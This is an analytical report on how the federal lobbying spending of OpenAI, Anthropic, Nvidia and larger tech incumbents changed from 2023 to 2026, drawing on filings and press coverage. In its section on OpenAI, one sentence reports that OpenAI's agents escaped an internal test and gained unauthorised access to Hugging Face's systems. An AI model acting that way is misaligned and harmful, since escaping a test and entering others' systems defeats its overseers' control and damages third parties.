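OpenAI's 2023 total covers only October to December, so the 577 percent rise in its annual totals from 2023 to 2024 overstates its growth. At that quarter's rate, a full year would have cost $1.04 million, and the increase to 2024 would have been 69 percent. The next two increases were 70 percent and 79 percent, so OpenAI's growth looks steady on this basis.

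Anthropic's year-on-year increases in 2026 show what a small starting figure does to a percentage:

| Quarter of 2026 | Increase on the same quarter of 2025 | In percent |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1.20 million | 333% |
| Second | $1.05 million | 114% |
| Third | $1.10 million | 109% |

In dollars, the three increases are nearly the same. The percentage increase fell by two-thirds after the first quarter because Anthropic's 2025 spending, the base for the comparison, rose from $360,000 in the first quarter to $920,000 in the second. Axios called the first increase a "stunning stat" and put it at 344 percent. Its figure is higher than 333 percent because it rounded Anthropic's reported $1.56 million to $1.6 million, and the small base magnified the difference.

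Comparing each company's latest quarter with its first in-house report has the same problem. OpenAI's spending is now almost six times its first figure and Nvidia's is 2.3 times, but their quarterly spending rose by similar amounts, $1.27 million for OpenAI and $1.21 million for Nvidia, because Nvidia started from a higher number. A company like Microsoft also can't easily show large percentage increases, since it has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge.

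Nvidia's growth from 2024 to 2025 is the least reliable figure of all. Infobae says Nvidia's spending rose the most steeply of the three, from $640,000 to $6 million, which would be an increase of more than 800 percent. Using the in-house total of $4.92 million, the increase would be 669 percent. Both calculations compare outside firms' fees alone in 2024 with Nvidia's full expenses in 2025. Outside fees alone seem to have risen from $640,000 to about $1.1 million, or roughly 70 percent. Nvidia's real increase was probably between 70 and 669 percent. The public record can't narrow that range much, because nobody outside the company knows what its own staff spent on lobbying in 2024. The 36 percent rise in 2026 is more reliable, since Nvidia's own reports cover both periods.

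### Nvidia's increases and export controls

At least one AI policy dispute has been under way in every quarter since 2023, so any rise in spending since then will coincide with one. That timing alone is weak evidence that the dispute caused the rise. The evidence is stronger if the company's report for that quarter lists the dispute, and stronger still if someone who knows about the decision explains why the budget went up.

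In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that limited sales of advanced AI chips to all but 18 countries. Nvidia's first in-house lobbying report, which covers that quarter, lists the rule by number, so the company's lobbyists worked on it. *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* (Zafar, 2025) connects the spending both to this rule and to the Trump administration's restriction on the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The second connection gets the order of events wrong, because the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China on 9 April 2025, after the quarter had ended.

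Nvidia's reported lobbying spending fell by a third, to $620,000, in the quarter when the H20 restriction took effect, even though the company expected the restriction to cost it $8 billion of sales in a single quarter. This suggests that threats to the business don't translate directly into lobbying budgets.

One quarter later, spending tripled to $1.9 million. Some of the money went to new outside firms. The Vogel Group began lobbying for Nvidia on 5 August 2025 and BGR Government Affairs on 14 August. BGR Government Affairs (2026) reported $120,000 in income from Nvidia for the fourth quarter. If Vogel charged about the same, the two firms would account for less than a fifth of the $1.28 million increase. Nvidia's in-house team also grew, from two lobbyists in its first report to five by the third quarter, which would account for some of the rest. The remainder could be trade association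 dues, state lobbying or executives' time.

Legis1 attributes the increase to several pressures, including bills to tighten controls on chip exports, antitrust scrutiny and the energy demands of data centres. These were real concerns, and Nvidia did lobby on one of the export bills, the Chip Security Act. It still listed that bill in its next two quarterly reports, and by early 2026 it had added two more export bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act. But its spending fell in both quarters, so the number of bills that threaten Nvidia is a poor guide to how much it spends.

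Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) says technology companies increased their lobbying in 2025 because they learned that success in Trump's Washington meant record spending, frequent visits to the White House and flattery of the president. That may be true of the industry, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia's spending rose from $620,000 in one quarter to $1.9 million in the next under the same president.

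Nvidia's latest increase in lobbying spending, from $1.25 million to $2.15 million in the third quarter of 2026, is its second largest. That quarter it lobbied on export controls, competition policy, quantum computing, 6G networks and responsible AI design, according to UA.News. Most of those subjects had appeared in its earlier reports.

### Anthropic's two jumps

Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 to $920,000 in the second quarter of 2025, and from $840,000 to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026. Those two increases make up almost two-thirds of its growth since its first report.

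The first jump coincided with a fight in Congress over state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have frozen enforcement of such laws for ten years, and Anthropic publicly opposed the freeze. The only evidence of a connection is the timing. Hiring is a more concrete explanation for at least part of the increase. Jared Powell, one of the lobbyists on LegiList's page for Anthropic, was a congressional chief of staff until April 2025, so he can't have joined the company before the second quarter.

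The second jump came in early 2026, when Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models in classified settings. Its report for the quarter lists defence procurement, "supply chain risk" and "acceptable use policy" among the issues it lobbied on, and Axios identified these as the central issues in the dispute. The report also names seven lobbyists, three of them new. One had been a deputy chief of staff in the House until January 2026, and another had handled Senate relations in the Biden White House.

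Anthropic lobbied on the Pentagon dispute and had almost doubled its team by the time it filed its report. It is less certain that the dispute prompted the hiring, because recruiting three experienced people usually takes months and the company may have decided on a larger team before the dispute became serious. The report also lists export controls, energy, health care, children's online safety and the federal budget.

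In June 2026, the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. PYMNTS, summarising the Financial Times, lists federal rules on releasing new models among the main subjects of lobbying after the halt. Anthropic's spending rose by $410,000 in the second quarter, but most of that quarter had passed before the halt. In the third quarter, the first full one after the halt, spending rose by $140,000, the smallest increase of the year. Either the halt had little effect on the budget, or Anthropic moved existing staff onto the issue.

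### OpenAI's steadier rise

OpenAI's largest quarter-to-quarter increases in lobbying spending were $300,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and $330,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending has never doubled from one quarter to the next.

OpenAI began lobbying in 2023 as lawmakers took a closer look at regulating AI, according to an earlier Financial Times analysis that PYMNTS summarised. It won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million on 16 June 2025, and in August the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, made ChatGPT available to all of them for $1 a year. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $620,000 to $920,000 in the quarter that ended in September. The extra spending cannot have won the Pentagon contract, which came before it, but a company with a new government customer has more reason to lobby.

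Tony Samp, a DLA Piper lobbyist who worked for OpenAI, made a similar point in July 2025, telling the Financial Times that the government was "a gigantic potential customer" and that businesses increasingly saw it as a partner. He was talking about business in general, but he is the only person quoted in this coverage who lobbied for one of the three companies. Legis1 instead attributes OpenAI's $920,000 quarter mainly to copyright and the need for federal support for data centres, but OpenAI had been lobbying on copyright since 2024 with much smaller budgets.

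Infobae points to two events to explain the increase in the third quarter of 2026. One was in July, when OpenAI's automated agents escaped from an internal test and gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's report for the quarter includes cybersecurity assessments of its most advanced models. The company had already listed cybersecurity as an issue in late 2025, but the specific entry on assessments may well be a response to the incident.

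The other event is an agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and other companies promised to regulate themselves through internal controls and outside audits. The quarter ended the next day, so any effect on third-quarter spending must have come from the negotiations beforehand. Infobae says only that the agreement and the spending coincided.

### Explanations for the rise as a whole

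Lobbyists and policy experts told the Financial Times that spending rose in the first half of 2026 because AI companies wanted more influence in Washington. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the companies wanted government support for AI as much as they wanted to deter regulation. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said AI raises the policy problems of several industries at once, including export controls, infrastructure, defence procurement and legal liability.

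Hoefer's explanation fits the filings well. Anthropic's report for early 2026 covers more than a dozen subjects, and each new subject gives a company a reason to hire another specialist. The explanation would also account for why spending at OpenAI and Anthropic kept rising after individual disputes ended. But it is an outsider's account and would fit almost any pattern of growth.

The Next Web connects the increases at OpenAI and Anthropic to the November 2026 midterm elections and to the two companies' plans to go public. A company preparing to go public has reason to settle its disputes with the government first. Nvidia, which has been public for decades, kept its spending flat in the first half of 2026 while the other two set records, which is consistent with this explanation. But the comparison covers only three companies, and Nvidia's spending rose faster than theirs in the third quarter.

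Spending fell at all three companies in the fourth quarter of 2025, by 3 percent at OpenAI, 17 percent at Anthropic and 23 percent at Nvidia. A lapse in funding closed much of the federal government from 1 October to 12 November. Axios observed in 2023 that deadlock in Congress reduces lobbying on major spending bills, and the shutdown may have had a similar effect. Because the three companies have different policy interests, a shared cause in Washington explains the simultaneous fall more easily than separate company decisions do.

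### Lobbying compared with revenue and market value

The comparison with revenue is most reliable for OpenAI, because its audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 leaked. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026).

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
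| In-house lobbying total | $1.76 million | $2.99 million |
| Lobbying per $1 million of revenue | $476 | $229 |

From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's lobbying spending grew by 70 percent while its revenue grew by about 250 percent, so lobbying's share of revenue fell by about half. The company spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, about 1,900 times what it spent on lobbying. Much of the growth in lobbying could simply be due to the company's rapid expansion across all departments.

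Nvidia's lobbying spending is even smaller relative to the money at stake in the decisions it lobbies on. If a change in export rules had restored 1 percent of the $8 billion in sales that Nvidia expected to lose in one quarter of 2025, the company would have gained $80 million in sales, about 16 times its reported lobbying spending for the whole year.

Market values give a rougher comparison. Infobae puts Nvidia's at $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 and about $6 trillion in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking valuations of up to $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. Based on the 2026 values, lobbying in the first nine months of that year came to 78 cents per $1 million of value at Nvidia, $2.68 at OpenAI and $3.76 at Anthropic. The OpenAI and Anthropic ratios use the valuations the companies hoped to get, so the true ratios could be higher. At any plausible valuation, all three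 companies could afford to spend many times more on lobbying.

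## How Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon compare

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The same article puts Amazon at $17.89 million, Google's parent Alphabet at $13.10 million and Microsoft at $9.36 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $11.04 million.

| Period | Meta | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
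|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | $5.1 million | $4.3 million | $3.0 million | $2.3 million |
| Q1 2025 | $8.0 million | $4.3 million | $3.0 million | about $2.5 million |
| Q2 2025 | $5.8 million | $4.5 million | $3.2 million | about $2.5 million |
| Q3 2025 | $5.8 million | $4.4 million | $3.6 million | $2.0 million |
| Q4 2025 | $6.5 million | $4.6 million | $3.4 million | $2.4 million |
| **All of 2025** | **$26.29 million** | **$17.89 million** | **$13.10 million** | **$9.36 million** |
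| Q1 2026 | $7.08 million | $4.4 million | $2.86 million | $2.6 million |
| Q2 2026 | $5.99 million | – | $3.57 million | $2.69 million |
| Q3 2026 | $5.9 million | – | – | at least $2 million |

A dash means the cited coverage gives no figure. The 2025 amounts come from four Axios articles: *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025), a third-quarter count published that October, and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Microsoft's figure for each of the first two quarters of 2025 is half of what remains after subtracting the third and fourth quarters from its annual total. Its figure for early 2026 is an Issue One count that the Tech Oversight Project relayed, and it may include subsidiaries. Meta's latest figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*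 (Gold, 2026).

The quarterly amounts for 2025 add up to $26.1 million for Meta and $17.8 million for Amazon, which match Bloomberg's totals after rounding. Google's add up to $13.2 million, so the $13.10 million under Alphabet's name is almost certainly Google's own spending. The news site Raw Story reports that Issue One's 2025 total for the whole Alphabet group is $16.62 million. It calls this the second-highest in Big Tech, but Issue One's review did not include Amazon, which spent more.

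Meta and Google spent more in 2025 than in 2024, while Amazon and Microsoft spent slightly less. Issue One counts spending more broadly, and its percentages imply that the Alphabet group spent about $14.8 million in 2024 and Microsoft about $10.3 million. In 2022, Microsoft spent at least $2 million a quarter, or at least $8 million for the year, according to reporting by The Verge that UA.News relayed.

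### Ratios and dollar gaps

In 2023 Meta's quarterly lobbying spending was about 20 times OpenAI's. By the third quarter of 2026 it was about four times as much.

| | Multiple of OpenAI's spending, 2023 | 2026 | Multiple of Anthropic's spending, 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 20 | 3.9 | 102 | 2.8 |
| Amazon | 17 | 4.3 | 86 | 2.8 |
| Google | 12 | 3.0 | 60 | 1.8 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 2.2 | 46 | 1.4 |

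The 2023 columns compare each incumbent's third-quarter spending with OpenAI's first in-house report, which covered the fourth quarter, and with the $50,000 minimum that Axios gave for Anthropic, which then had only outside firms. If those firms had earned $60,000, Meta's multiple would be 85, not 102. The 2026 columns compare spending in the same quarter, which is the third for Meta, the second for Google and Microsoft, and the first for Amazon.

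The ratios fell mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic started from almost nothing. Meta's quarterly spending rose by $800,000 over the three years and OpenAI's by $1.27 million, so the gap between them shrank by only a tenth, from $4.84 million to $4.37 million. The gap between Meta and Anthropic shrank by a quarter, to $3.79 million.

Microsoft is the exception, spending $720,000 more than Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic may already have overtaken Microsoft, since it spent $2.11 million in the third quarter, more than Microsoft spent in the third quarter of 2025.

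### What an incumbent's total pays for

These ratios cover all of each company's lobbying, and most of the subjects the incumbents lobby on have little to do with AI. Meta's *Political engagement* web page lists data privacy, content issues related to Section 230 (the law that shields websites from liability for what users post), competition, youth safety and AI among its lobbying subjects. Axios found that in the second quarter of 2025 Amazon lobbied on AI as well as satellite communications, music licensing, taxes, fraud, trade and telehealth.

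Meta reported spending $7.08 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. The text Quiver Quantitative copied from the report begins with cybersecurity, encryption, election integrity, content policy and terrorism. It then lists political advertising, misinformation, privacy legislation, broadband spectrum, local media, taxes on digital services, corporate tax and free trade agreements. AI appears elsewhere in the report. Axios found that Meta also lobbied that quarter on AI issues, chips, AI workforce training, copyright and children's online safety.

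Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 is easier to sort because it gives titles for more than 100 bills. It uses 19 issue codes, while OpenAI's report for the end of 2025 uses three.

| Subject | Examples from Google's report |
|---|---|
| AI | Generative AI and copyright, AI tools for education, AI in health care, a bill on the transparency of foundation models |
| Child safety | Kids Online Safety Act, App Store Accountability Act, several bills on sexual exploitation |
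| Privacy and security | Mobile location data, data breaches, encryption, government access to communications |
| Competition | Online advertising, app stores, American Innovation and Choice Online Act |
| Tax | International tax reform, digital services taxes, deductions for research costs |
| Trade | China tariffs, the review of the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, EU rules for digital platforms |
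| Partly AI | Chip exports, electricity for data centres, cloud contracts with the military |
| Other | Skilled immigration, broadband, small businesses, the opioid crisis |

Seven of the 19 pages mention AI by name, and all seven also cover other subjects. The page on consumer issues lists 41 bills, about 11 of them on AI, chatbots or deepfakes. Even the science page, which has the most general AI entries, includes the Fix Our Forests Act.

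Google spent $3.57 million that quarter. If it had spent the same amount on each page, the seven that mention AI would account for about $1.3 million, slightly more than OpenAI's total of $1.2 million. The science page alone would account for about $190,000. Nothing in the report suggests that Google divided its money evenly, so neither number is an estimate of its AI lobbying. But the range shows that Google may not have outspent OpenAI on AI, even though its total spending was almost three times as large. OpenAI and Anthropic may spend more on AI policy than some of the incumbents do.

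### Meta and the Kids Online Safety Act

Some subjects can't be sorted into AI and non-AI lobbying. The Kids Online Safety Act would require online platforms to do more to protect minors. Meta has an interest in the bill because it owns Facebook and Instagram, but it also offers AI chatbots. In July 2026, Axios described congressional concern about child protection at Meta as a longstanding issue that now conflicted with the company's chatbot plans.

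The bill also has AI provisions, and Anthropic reported lobbying on them in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has no social network, so for Anthropic the bill is an AI issue. When Meta lists the bill, it could be referring to discussions of Instagram's recommendations, chatbots, or both. Google lists the bill on the same page as bills aimed specifically at chatbots, including the SAFE Bots Act and the Children Harmed by AI Technology Act.

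Meta's aims for the act are disputed. Issue One, a critic of the industry, wrote in July 2026 that the company had worked behind the scenes to insert "poison pill language" into Senate negotiations. It said the provision would have given the industry total immunity from claims about child safety and privacy, ending thousands of lawsuits over social media's role in depression, suicide, sexual abuse and other harms. Lobbying reports can neither confirm nor refute this account. The lawsuits concern social media, but immunity that broad would presumably have covered chatbots as well.

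Meta's social media business alone would give it enough reason to lobby on child safety. In August, the company agreed with 52 attorneys general to pay up to about $18.59 billion to resolve litigation over teenagers' mental health (Meta, 2026). The maximum is roughly 700 times what Meta spent on lobbying in 2025.

The incumbents also have different interests in child-safety bills, though lobbying on these bills need not involve AI. contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*, which matches bill numbers to lobbying reports, lists the App Store Accountability Act in six reports filed for Meta between January 2025 and September 2026, and the Kids Online Safety Act in two. Google's report lists the App Store Accountability Act too, and Apple has lobbied on bills that would make app stores verify users' ages. Such a requirement would fall on Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, and could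 spare Meta some of the work of checking ages itself.

### Whether AI drove the incumbents' growth

The incumbents account for much less of the recent growth in the industry's lobbying spending than the newer companies do. News coverage often links the rise in Big Tech's lobbying to AI. Munis (2026) reported in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* that the industry's spending had nearly doubled since 2020 as concern grew over social media and AI companies tried to shape regulation. That is a fair description of the industry as a whole.

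Issue One's totals for 11 companies and their trade associations rose by about $3.7 million between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Over the same period, in-house spending rose by $2.25 million at Anthropic, $1.04 million at OpenAI and $980,000 at Nvidia. These increases add up to $4.27 million, so everyone else in the group, including Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft, must have spent about $600,000 less than a year earlier. (Amazon is not part of this group either, but its spending barely changed between the first quarters of the two years.)

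If AI were the main driver, the incumbents' spending should also have risen in the years when AI became a bigger political issue. It often didn't:

- In 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, Google's lobbying was steady, and Axios noted that some of the biggest companies had reduced their spending compared with past years.
- In 2025, Amazon and Microsoft spent slightly less than in 2024. Both were investing heavily in AI, and Congress was considering a freeze on state AI laws.
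- In the first nine months of 2026, Meta spent about $19 million, some 4 percent less than in the same months of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both spent far more than a year earlier.

Comparing the third quarters of 2023 and 2025 gives a similar result. Google's spending rose by 20 percent, Meta's by 14 percent and Amazon's by 2 percent, while Microsoft's fell by 13 percent. Together the four companies spent 7 percent more.

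Antitrust litigation is one possible explanation for Meta's increase from 2024 to 2025. Meta spent $8 million in the first quarter of 2025, the highest figure in the table, and Axios connected this to the Federal Trade Commission's case over Meta's ownership of Instagram and WhatsApp. Google was also in court, over remedies in a Justice Department case. However, Meta's spending fell by more than 25% in the next quarter, while its case was still under way. The first quarter was also Meta's most expensive in 2026, so part of both peaks could be costs incurred at the start of the year, such as trade association dues.

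The growth in Meta's lobbying spending doesn't seem to have gone to outside firms. Meta's yearly amounts on contributions.fyi ranged from $3.3 million to $3.8 million between 2021 and 2025, peaking in 2022. These are far below Meta's in-house totals, so they are probably what Meta paid outside firms. If so, Meta paid those firms slightly less in 2025 than in 2022, and its own staff, overhead or association dues must explain the increase.

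A technology company's lobbying can grow quickly without AI as the main reason. AI is a smaller part of Apple's lobbying, yet Apple spent a record $3.1 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 72 percent from $1.8 million three years earlier. Meta's spending rose 16 percent over the same period. UA.News lists Apple's subjects that quarter as intellectual property, tariffs, children's online safety, competition and US chip manufacturing.

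AI changed what the incumbents lobbied on. In Google's report for the fourth quarter of 2025, the page on labour and competition listed one bill, about online advertising. Two quarters later the same page listed 24, half of them with "AI" in the title, including bills on AI training for workers, veterans and small businesses. Google's lobbying spending rose only about 5 percent over the same period, from $3.4 million to $3.57 million. An established team can take on a dozen AI bills at little extra cost, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to hire their first lobbyists.

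Subjects other than AI also grew. Google added ten bills to its consumer page over the same two quarters. Six were about scams, and two had "AI" in the title.

### xAI, Scale AI and ByteDance

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Issue One's figures for the second quarter do not list xAI separately. They do include X, the social network in the same group, which spent $190,000, compared with $160,000 in the third quarter of 2023. If xAI's lobbyists now work under SpaceX's name, the cost would appear in a total that also covers rockets and satellites. X's $190,000 is therefore a poor measure of how much Musk's companies spend on AI policy.

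Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, spent $200,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, up from $150,000 in the previous quarter. That was probably at least a few times what Anthropic's outside firms earned. C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses, spent $60,000. These figures are three years old, so they show only that some smaller AI companies were lobbying before OpenAI filed its first report.

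By contrast, lobbying spending has fallen at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok and a large AI developer. The company spent a record $3.8 million in the third quarter of 2023. In the second quarter of 2026, ByteDance and the American-owned joint venture that now runs TikTok in the United States together spent $1.88 million, about half as much. ByteDance's main problem in Washington was a possible ban on TikTok, which the joint venture was set up to avoid.

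## In-house teams and the outside firms they hire

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic paid 324 federal lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One. More than half worked for Alphabet or Meta. OpenAI named four in-house lobbyists at the end of 2025. Nvidia named five and Anthropic named seven in early 2026. The other lobbyists for these three companies worked for outside firms.

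### What each kind of lobbyist provides

In-house lobbyists work for one company, so they can find out what it plans to release, bring an engineer to a meeting and tell a Senate aide which wording the company would accept. Outside lobbyists usually know less about the technology and more about particular offices in Washington, often because they used to work in them. Tony Samp, DLA Piper's lobbyist for OpenAI, had been a senior policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich. ProPublica's page on Samp's work for OpenAI lists the CREATE AI Act of 2023, which Heinrich sponsored. Companies want "friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives," Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune (2026).

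A company new to lobbying usually hires an outside firm first because this is faster than hiring its own lobbyist and easier to undo. The firm already has lobbyists and contacts, and only has to register the new client within 45 days. To lobby in-house, the company has to find an experienced lobbyist, often before it knows which committees and agencies will matter most to it, and start filing its own reports. If the firm is a poor fit, the company can end the contract after a quarter or two.

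Anthropic and Nvidia both followed this order, while OpenAI registered its first firm and its first employee almost together.

All three companies kept hiring outside firms after they had their own lobbyists, so the firms are more than a stopgap. One reason is the range of subjects the companies lobby on. Joseph Hoefer, the lobbyist who compared AI to several regulated industries at once, told the Financial Times that "No single playbook covers that," according to PYMNTS. A company can hire one firm for its contacts on defence committees and another for energy, without employing a specialist in each.

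AI developers can also lobby through trade associations. OpenAI belongs to TechNet and is a partner of Chamber of Progress, both of which lobby Congress, according to the Revolving Door Project. An association can argue for a position that several members share, but it has to avoid subjects on which they disagree. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded another industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to engage with governments on AI policy, but Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) relayed a Reuters report that the group did not plan to lobby.

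### OpenAI

OpenAI started with one in-house lobbyist, Chan Park, in October 2023. By the end of 2025, it had also named Meghan Dorn, Justin Oswald and Matt Rimkunas as lobbyists. Over the same period, it hired five outside firms. The fees below come from the Revolving Door Project.

| Firm | Registration took effect | Lobbyists identified | Fees, 2023 to 2025 | Fees, Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
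| DLA Piper | 2 October 2023 | Tony Samp | $590,000 | $50,000 |
| Akin Gump | 21 November 2023 | Ed Pagano, Reginald Babin, Hans Rickhoff, Casey Higgins | $640,000 | $80,000 |
| Hogan Lovells | 11 January 2024 | Norm Coleman | $20,000 | – |
| Miller Strategies | 11 November 2024 | Jeffrey Miller, Jonathan Hiler | $680,000 | $150,000 |
| Mercury Public Affairs | – | Cheri Bustos | $120,000 | $50,000 |
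| **Total** | | | **$2.05 million** | **$330,000** |

Akin Gump's team included former aides to leaders of both parties. Babin had been chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, who was Senate majority leader when OpenAI hired the firm, and Higgins had advised the former Republican Speaker Paul Ryan on policy and trade. Hogan Lovells assigned one lobbyist, Coleman, who had been a Republican senator until 2009. The firm signed its registration 57 days after the effective date, 12 days past the deadline. Its fee was small, so the work was probably brief. Congress.wiki lists Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman, as Mercury's lobbyist for OpenAI.

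If OpenAI's in-house expenses include these fees, as they should, outside firms accounted for 41 percent of its lobbying spending from 2023 to 2025 and 32 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The remaining $690,000 that quarter went to the company's own staff, overhead and association dues. OpenAI seems to be moving more of its federal lobbying in-house, although one quarter is limited evidence.

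OpenAI also hires firms to lobby state governments, and their fees don't count towards its federal total because it uses Method A. In 2025 it paid DeVeau Burr Group $151,250 for work in California and Bolton-St. Johns $137,500 in New York, each about as much as Miller Strategies received in one quarter of 2026. In Texas, which requires only a range to be reported, OpenAI's own lobbying and three outside firms cost between about $900,000 and $1.69 million over 2025 and 2026. A former chief of staff to Governor Greg Abbott founded one of those firms, DTH Strategies, so OpenAI appears to choose state firms for much the same reasons as federal ones.

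### Anthropic

Anthropic began lobbying in 2023 through outside firms, including Aquia Group. According to Congress.wiki, Aquia reported $240,000 from Anthropic across four filings, the latest in January 2026. The firm's work covered AI infrastructure, export controls, procurement standards and the GAIN AI Act, a bill on chip exports.

Since registering itself in March 2024, Anthropic has named eight in-house lobbyists, according to LegiList. Seven appear in its reports for both the first and second quarters of 2026: Mary Croghan, Leah Graham, Jared Powell, Brian Peters, Anthony Cimino, Benjamin Merkel and Justin Maturo. The eighth, Rachel Appleton, is a former counsel to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

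Anthropic's report for the first quarter of 2026 marks Cimino, Merkel and Maturo as new. On the form, "new" means that the company had not previously listed the person as a lobbyist, though they may already have worked there. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Merkel was already a legislative analyst at Anthropic in May 2025. The team of registered lobbyists grew from four to seven, but at least one of the three additions was an existing employee. Hiring therefore explains less of Anthropic's spending increase in early 2026 than it would if all three had just joined.

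The reports also show how the team began to divide its work. In the first quarter, Anthropic filed under three issue codes and listed all seven lobbyists under each. In the second, it used seven codes and listed smaller groups under the four narrower subjects. Cimino and Graham covered child safety, the same two and Powell covered health care, Cimino, Maturo and Powell covered energy, and five people covered labour issues. All seven still appear under computing, science and defence, so those entries show little about who did what. Cimino, who signed the second-quarter report, appears under every code, which suggests that he runs the team.

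Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic also hired at least four outside firms:

| Firm | Start | Lobbyists identified | Experience they offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce Government Relations | 1 November 2025 | 6 | Republican leadership offices in the House, Trump's first White House |
| Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid | 17 December 2025 | 4 | Republican offices in both chambers |
| Avenue Solutions | 1 January 2026 | 3 | Democratic offices in the Senate |
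| Ballard Partners | By 14 April 2026 | At least 2 | Trump's second White House |

These firms supplied at least 15 lobbyists, compared with three new in-house lobbyists. Fierce Government Relations registered to lobby on export controls, energy, permits and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid listed only the "safety, development and use" of AI. The three lobbyists at Avenue Solutions include former aides to Senators Ted Kennedy and Ben Nelson, according to *Avenue Solutions Takes on Claude's Developer* (2026), an item in the public relations trade publication O'Dwyer's.

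The new firms account for some of Anthropic's $720,000 increase in the first quarter of 2026, but probably not most of it. If the first three each charged $60,000, as Aquia did on average, they would have added at most $180,000, or a quarter of the increase. Better-connected firms can charge more; Miller Strategies, for example, charged OpenAI $150,000 that quarter.

Fierce's form also probably contains a mistake. It lists the same three past government jobs, word for word, for two of its lobbyists, Kirk Blalock and Kirsten Chadwick. The firm may have copied one lobbyist's history into the other's entry. GAO found that past government jobs are the least reliable part of lobbying reports.

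### Nvidia

Nvidia relied on outside firms, including Tiber Creek Group and the Nickles Group, until it registered its own lobbyists on 31 March 2025. Its first in-house report names two people, Ned Finkle and Stewart Barber. Finkle, who signed the report, lists no government posts. Barber had worked for the US Trade Representative and in the White House during Trump's first term, which is useful experience because Nvidia's main concern is export policy.

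By the third quarter of 2025 the team had grown to five. The three additions, as Nvidia's report for early 2026 describes them, were:

- Zachary Isakowitz, who had worked at the Treasury during Trump's first term and then as legislative director to Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman.
- Flynn Rico-Johnson, a policy adviser at the Federal Communications Commission until June 2025 and before that a senior aide to Doris Matsui, a Democratic congresswoman.
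- David Shahoulian, an assistant secretary of homeland security in 2021 and a former chief counsel on the House Judiciary Committee under Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat.

Two of the three came from Democratic offices, although Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. Most bills need some Democratic votes to pass the Senate, and Nvidia's first report listed nobody with experience on the Democratic side.

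Nvidia's larger team covered the same subjects as before. The company used the same five issue codes in early 2025 and early 2026 (trade, energy, labour, computing and defence) and listed its whole team under each. It probably hired to reach more offices. Individual lobbyists may still specialise, because a company can list everyone under every issue even if one person does most of the work on it.

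Nvidia kept hiring outside firms after it registered, including the Vogel Group and BGR Government Affairs in August 2025. If it paid its outside firms about $450,000 a quarter in total, and the others each charged about as much as BGR, it used three or four firms in 2026.

### How the teams compare

The table uses data from the first quarter of 2026, except for OpenAI's in-house team (previous quarter) and Nvidia's outside firms (late 2025).

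| Company | In-house lobbyists | Outside firms | Outside lobbyists identified | Total, by Issue One's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | At least 3 | 13 | – |
| OpenAI | 4 | 4 | 8 | – |
| Nvidia | 5 | At least 2 | – | – |
| Alphabet | – | – | – | 88 |
| Meta | – | – | – | 86 |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | – |

Most of the outside lobbyists' names come from registration forms, so some may have stopped working for the client since the forms were filed, and others may have joined. The totals for Alphabet and Meta, which Fortune published, include both in-house and outside lobbyists. Amazon is missing because Issue One did not include it in the count.

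By a rough estimate, Microsoft's lobbying team may have been about as large as Meta's. The six companies had 307 lobbyists that quarter, and 30 of them worked for two or more of the companies, according to Issue One. Each person counts once in that total, so the six companies' separate lists would contain at least 337 names. Subtracting Alphabet's and Meta's lobbyists leaves at least 163 for the other four companies, and the table accounts for 37 of those. The remaining 126 or so worked for Microsoft, for Nvidia's outside firms, or for OpenAI and Anthropic without appearing in the table, and Microsoft probably had most of them.

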